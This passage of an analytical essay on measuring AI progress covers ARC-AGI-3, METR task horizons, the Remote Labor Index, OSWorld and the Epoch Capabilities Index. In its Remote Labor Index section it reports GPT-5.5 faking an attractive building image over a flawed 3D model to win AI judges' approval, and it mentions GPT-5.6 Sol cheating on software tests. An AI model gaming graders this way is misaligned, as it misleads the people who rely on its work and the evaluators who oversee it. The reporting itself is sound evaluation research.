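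On the 17 private games, whose rules did not appear in training, the model's score rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also improved by an average of 4.1 points (95% interval 2.1 to 6.2) on four outside benchmarks unrelated to grid games. The clearest gains were in deciphering codes (4.8 points) and in choosing experiments to discover a hidden rule (2.3 points). The model gained 6.1 points on a test of whether it looks for evidence against its own ideas, but that gain could have been due to chance.

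Practice on one kind of puzzle can produce a real but modest gain elsewhere. A further experiment on eight other games, in which the researchers sometimes told the models the rules in advance, shows what the model mainly learned.

| Model | Score without the rules | Score with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after ten rounds of training | 15.9 | 47.7 |
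| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 98.6 |

Training made the Qwen model much better at following rules it already had, but only somewhat better at discovering rules. Opus 5 and Astra play almost perfectly once they have the rules, so their remaining weakness is discovering them, which is the ability ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test.

These results may not apply to the strongest models. The effect depends on the model, since a smaller Qwen model learned nothing useful from the same training. A company could also train on thousands of games instead of 22.

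### From test scores to real work

A model can pass every puzzle test and still be of little use in a job. In 2025, METR compared automatic grading with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, attempted each task without seeing the tests.

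According to METR's *Research Update*, 38% of the agent's solutions passed the tests, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 solutions by hand and found none good enough for the projects to accept as it stood. The four that had passed the tests would have needed an estimated 26 more minutes of work on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one of them didn't do its main job correctly.

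The study is small. If half of all passing solutions were acceptable, there would still be a 6% chance of finding none among four. The two projects also have unusually high standards, the agent's harness was basic, and the people who estimated the repair times had not written the original code. Stronger models have come out since. The result is still a good reason to doubt that a 10-point gain on an automatically graded benchmark means 10% more finished work. METR thought that agents might be improving at documentation and tidiness about as fast as at the core task, but from a lower level. In that case, benchmark gains would be real, but gains in useful work would come later.

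The Remote Labor Index is graded by people rather than automatically. Its 240 projects are paid freelance work, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Graders at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, compare each AI result with a professional's work and judge whether a client would accept it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months, which closed 14% of the gap to 100%.

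Claude Fable 5 set the new record, but the testers could score only 218 of its 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. It succeeded on about 35 of them. Its score on all 240 would have been between 14.6%, if it had failed the other 22, and about 24%, if it had succeeded on all of them. Even the lower figure is well above the 8.3% of the runner-up, Opus 4.8.

The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% is five times its standard error, so luck in the choice of projects can't explain it. But the harness for the latest agents let them operate graphical programs directly, and it included a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. If the first agents had less help, some of the rise came from the harness rather than the models.

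The testers also tried replacing the human judges with AI judges, which ranked the models correctly but scored them far too high. They gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it got from human judges, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the flaws, and current agents are bad at using that kind of software. If the testers had switched from human to AI judges between two reports, Opus 4.8 would have appeared to jump from 8.3% to about 21%.

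The index shows that agents were improving at real work, from a very low level, in the months before the summer's jumps on ARC-AGI-3. It doesn't show whether those jumps carried over to freelance work, because the reported results don't include Opus 5 or Astra.

### The case against private tests

Private tests are expensive to write because each task has to be new, sound and secret, so they tend to be small and their scores imprecise. They are also expensive to run. Astra's cheapest full run on ARC-AGI-3's 55 semi-private games cost about $17,000, according to ARC Prize, and the Remote Labor Index requires paying people to examine every project.

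Secrecy also makes a test hard to audit. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) is an unusually secret benchmark of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model must find the best move in each. Epoch doesn't name the game, so that nobody can prepare for it, and it publishes no prompts, examples or logs. This protects well against targeted training, but outsiders can't check whether the answers are right or what ability the puzzles measure. The errors in 42% of problems in Epoch's own FrontierMath show why such checks matter.

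Held-out tasks are also not completely secret, because they pass through the developer's servers when a tester runs a commercial model. Many companies promise not to store or use such data, but Sculley and colleagues note that testers have to trust the company to keep its policy and every employee with access to follow it. Lukas Donkers of ARC Prize told Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that AI labs could train on the private games if they leaked. The foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of that risk.

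Sculley and colleagues would give up reproducibility to keep a test free of leaks if they had to choose. They have an interest in this view, since Kaggle hosts contests built around secret data. But it seems right for judging a sudden jump, because a public test that anyone can repeat is of little use if the new model has already seen the answers.

Testers can often avoid the choice by publishing part of a test. Half of the tasks in FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of factual accuracy, are public, so outsiders can inspect them and compare each model's scores on the two halves. LiveBench regularly adds questions and keeps the most recent ones secret. Once testers retire old tasks, anyone can look for faults in them. Testers still have to rerun the previous top-scoring model on the new tasks, since these may be harder or easier than the old ones.

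## One month against the longer trend

We need the pace over a longer period to judge whether a month in which AI closed half the gap was unusual. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, has a longer record than ARC-AGI-3. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that the best OSWorld score rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, compared with about 72.4% for the students who provided the human baseline. OSWorld's creators reported the 12% in April 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5, the model that scored 66.3%, came out in November 2025. The gap therefore shrank from 60.4 points to 6.1 in 18 or 19 months.

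number of halvings = log₂(old gap / new gap) = log₂(60.4 / 6.1) = 3.3

The gap halved 3.3 times in 18 months, or about once every 5.5 months. If it had halved every month instead, only about 3% of it would have remained after five months, and the best agents would have scored over 70% by September 2024. At the average pace, 53% of the gap would have remained.

The table gives the same calculation for two other agent benchmarks in Stanford's report and for ARC-AGI-3.

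| Benchmark | Best score | Human baseline | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 20% to 74.5% | 92% | January to September 2025 | 4 months |
| OSWorld | 12% to 66.3% | 72.4% | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.5 months |
| WebArena | 15% to 74.3% | 78.2% | 2023 to early 2026 | 7 to 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% to 62.7% | 100% | March to September 2026 | 4 months |

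From March to September, including the slow spring, the gap on ARC-AGI-3 halved about as fast as the gap on GAIA did a year earlier. Progress was fast in the summer, but over the full six months it was not exceptional for an agent benchmark.

Halving times for the gap to human performance can mislead when the gap is small, because a steady gain in points closes a growing share of what remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% on OSWorld in September 2025, and Opus 4.5 scored 4.9 points higher eight weeks later. That is a rise of 2.7 points a month, about the same as the 2.8 points a month before September. Yet it closed 45% of the remaining gap, which had previously halved only about every seven months. The gain also amounts to only 18 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, or about 1.4 standard errors.

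The halving time also depends on the human baseline. It would be 10 or 11 months instead of 5.5 if the baseline were 90%, roughly what someone would score by getting every valid OSWorld task right. Part of the rise may also come from XLANG's repairs to the tasks in 2025, since the 12% score predates them.

Once AI passes the baseline, there is no gap left to halve. The aggregator gentic.news, whose figures call for some caution, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 82.8% on the corrected version, with about ten models above the students' score. It reports that Opus 4.7's score followed changes to the harness that fixed a zoom tool and let the model write up to eight times as much per turn.

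### Pooling many benchmarks

Epoch AI tries to get around these problems by combining many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method assumes that each model has a single level of ability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness. The expected score then follows the S-curve described earlier:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

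A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the scores at once. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as the tests have enough models in common to link them. If models A and B took one test and B and C took another, the fit can place A relative to C. Researchers can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate, so the index has no ceiling at 100%.

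Pooling smooths jumps because it averages a surprise on one benchmark with the results on all the others. Suppose 20 benchmarks count equally, and a new model's estimated gain over the last is 20 index points on one of them and 2 points on each of the other 19. The pooled gain is 2.9 points. If each benchmark's estimate has an independent error of 6 points, the error of the average is about 1.3 points.

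Because the index pools several benchmarks, it can hide a real breakthrough. If a model has learned to discover the rules of unfamiliar games, and only one benchmark in the pool tests this, the index will barely move. A steady index is therefore good evidence that AI isn't suddenly improving at everything, but weak evidence against a large gain in one ability. Pooling also doesn't cancel out errors that the benchmarks share. If companies train their models on exactly the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain, the whole pool will overstate progress.

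Epoch estimates that the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster, which could be a slight acceleration or a difference in the models and benchmarks included.

A rate of 14 points a year is about 1.2 points a month. If a new model takes the lead about every seven weeks, each new leader adds a little under two points on average. So even steady progress would look uneven from month to month, with no change in some months and two or three months' worth of gains in others.

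### Task lengths that outgrow the test

METR's time horizon avoids the human gap in a different way, by measuring task length. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits an S-curve to each agent's results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks take a human expert longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve puts that chance at 50%.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 revision, they grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

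This roughly agrees with the index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, though, because the rule comes from models that METR had already tested.

The measurement gets much less precise for the strongest models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the data don't show where it would start to fail.

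Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, discusses METR's February estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours. That was twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. On the usual trend, a six-hour horizon would have grown to about 8.5 hours in that time. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the result was compatible with no progress, the usual trend or much faster progress. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

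The choice of tasks can also produce a jump in scores. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, another forum post, argues that the mix of tasks in METR's set could give several new models high 50% horizons at about the same time, without a matching jump in capability. The results from different companies would then look like independent evidence of progress, even though the same quirk of the test had raised them all.

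METR's rules also affect its time-horizon estimates. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

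Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the horizon measures very little of substance. The tasks have automatic scoring, involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes, and the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do any 12-hour job. They matter less for the trend, because a test that is too easy by a constant factor would still give the right doubling time. The trend would mislead only if models were improving faster on such tasks than on ordinary work, and METR's results on judgement are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

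### OpenAI's figures for its own research

Records of real work are a useful check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The first of these increases closed 30% of the gap to 100% in seven months, a halving time of about 14 months. At OSWorld's average pace, agents would have closed 59% of the gap in the same time. But agents may not be able to reach 100% here, because benchmarks sometimes include ambiguous or impossible tasks.

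The same figures look much better when judged by task length. October's agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than March's agents did on tasks half as long (23%). The task length agents could handle at the same success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is compatible with METR's trend.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the gain may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Suppose a company gives its agents only these two kinds of work. If monitoring rises from 20% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47%, even though the agents haven't improved. Researchers may also hand over harder problems as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the progress.

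Naam uses these records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. After allowing for unsolvable tasks and broken tools, he estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. Extrapolating from the ECI to METR's scale gives a task length 33 times his estimate for OpenAI. Some of this difference arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold speedup would leave a factor of about three unexplained.

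He also finds that the 80% length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This is consistent with the doubling at lower success rates, because agents can start to complete some long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Extending OpenAI's two pairs of figures to shorter tasks with an S-curve gives an 80% length of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These are crude estimates, far outside the range of the data, but they show how the same agents can seem to improve quickly or hardly at all, depending on which success rate a reader looks at.

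### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. The best-known aggressive forecast is AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates its own development and progress becomes extremely fast. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on LessWrong, Aaron Staley noted that the scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The record was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% in August, so it rose 11 of the predicted 21 points, or about half.

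In August 2025, another commenter in the thread thought that METR's result for GPT-5 was strong evidence against the scenario's steepest curve. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the curve reached four hours by the end of the year. The commenter couldn't see how any company would release a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon by then. Naam's version of METR's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve predicted. However, METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, so the two models' figures aren't strictly comparable.

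The scenario was less accurate about real work. Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of the research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. The scenario assumed that real tasks would be harder than METR's, though apparently not by that much.

Cautious forecasts have also been wrong. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 15% to 30% in 2026. METR's team didn't expect a substantial speed-up either, but later investigated Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

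People cited these cases to make particular points, so we can't use them to judge how accurate forecasters are in general. But they show the risk of abandoning a forecast because of one result. Readers who stopped expecting fast progress after GPT-5 would have had to change their minds again within about eight months.

### Noise or acceleration

People who see jumps as noise around a steady trend can point to the wide error margins, the uneven timing of releases and the stability of the pooled index. They expect ordinary months to follow an exceptional one, by regression to the mean. Some accept that progress has been unusually fast but think the fast pace is temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on practice tasks, and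 can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their computing budget.

The opposing view is that the jumps are early signs of acceleration. The best evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main estimate that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of this speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. If that is right, the acceleration, unlike luck, could feed on itself, because better models would help build still better ones.

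The estimate depends on unreleased models. Adding the newest internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could reasonably argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index measures easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR puts the true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR had found most convincing, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

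Naam also points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Suppose a company starts a year seven index points behind the leader and ends it level, while the leader gains the usual 14 points. The company has gained 21 points, 1.5 times as many as the leader, but the frontier hasn't sped up. OpenAI's figure of 16.4 points a year suggests that progress at the frontier has sped up much less than at Anthropic, if at all.

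A jump can also be a real but one-off step, a third possibility besides noise and acceleration. A new training method might make models better all at once without changing the pace of later progress. The three explanations predict different results after a jump. Suppose the pooled index normally rises by 1.2 points a month but gains 4 points in a single month. The table shows how much further it should rise from that month's level under each explanation.

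| What happened | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extra points were measurement error | 0.7 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| One-off step, then the usual pace | 3.5 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| The pace doubled | 7.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 |

If the pace has really doubled, the gains should also appear at more than one company, and eventually in records of real work like OpenAI's. The other companies should stay close to the old trend if one company's harness or training data caused a one-time jump.

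### How many months of data would tell them apart

A single month's gain is weak evidence of a change in pace. If each reading of the index has an error of 2 points, the change between two readings has an error of 2.8 points, while doubling the pace would raise the expected monthly gain by only 1.2 points, from 1.2 to 2.4. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the pace had doubled should raise that estimate to only about 26% after seeing a gain of 4 points, which is more than three times the normal monthly gain.

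More readings help quickly, because the pace has longer to show itself. With n monthly readings, and assuming independent errors:

standard error of the monthly pace = error of one reading × √(12 / (n × (n² − 1)))

With six readings and an error of 2 points, the standard error is 0.48 points a month. The difference between the normal pace and double that pace is then about 2.4 standard errors. The next table shows how many monthly readings it takes for the difference to reach two standard errors, assuming we know the normal pace of 14 points a year exactly.

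| New pace compared with the old | Extra points per month | Readings needed, error of 2 points | Readings needed, error of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 6 | 9 |
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.3 times | 0.35 | 12 | 19 |

These numbers are somewhat optimistic. Even a real acceleration would miss the two-standard-error threshold fairly often, so it makes sense to wait for a few more readings. Starting the count at the most striking month also makes an acceleration look more likely than it is. It would be safer to use only the months after the jump.

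METR's estimate for Anthropic covers about a year, which is long enough to detect a doubling and perhaps a much smaller change. It should therefore get far more weight in a forecast than any single jump on ARC-AGI-3, despite the missing evidence. For the frontier as a whole, the first six readings after July's jump would run from August 2026 to January 2027. Between the first and last of these, the ECI should rise by about 12 points if the pace has doubled and closer to six if it hasn't.
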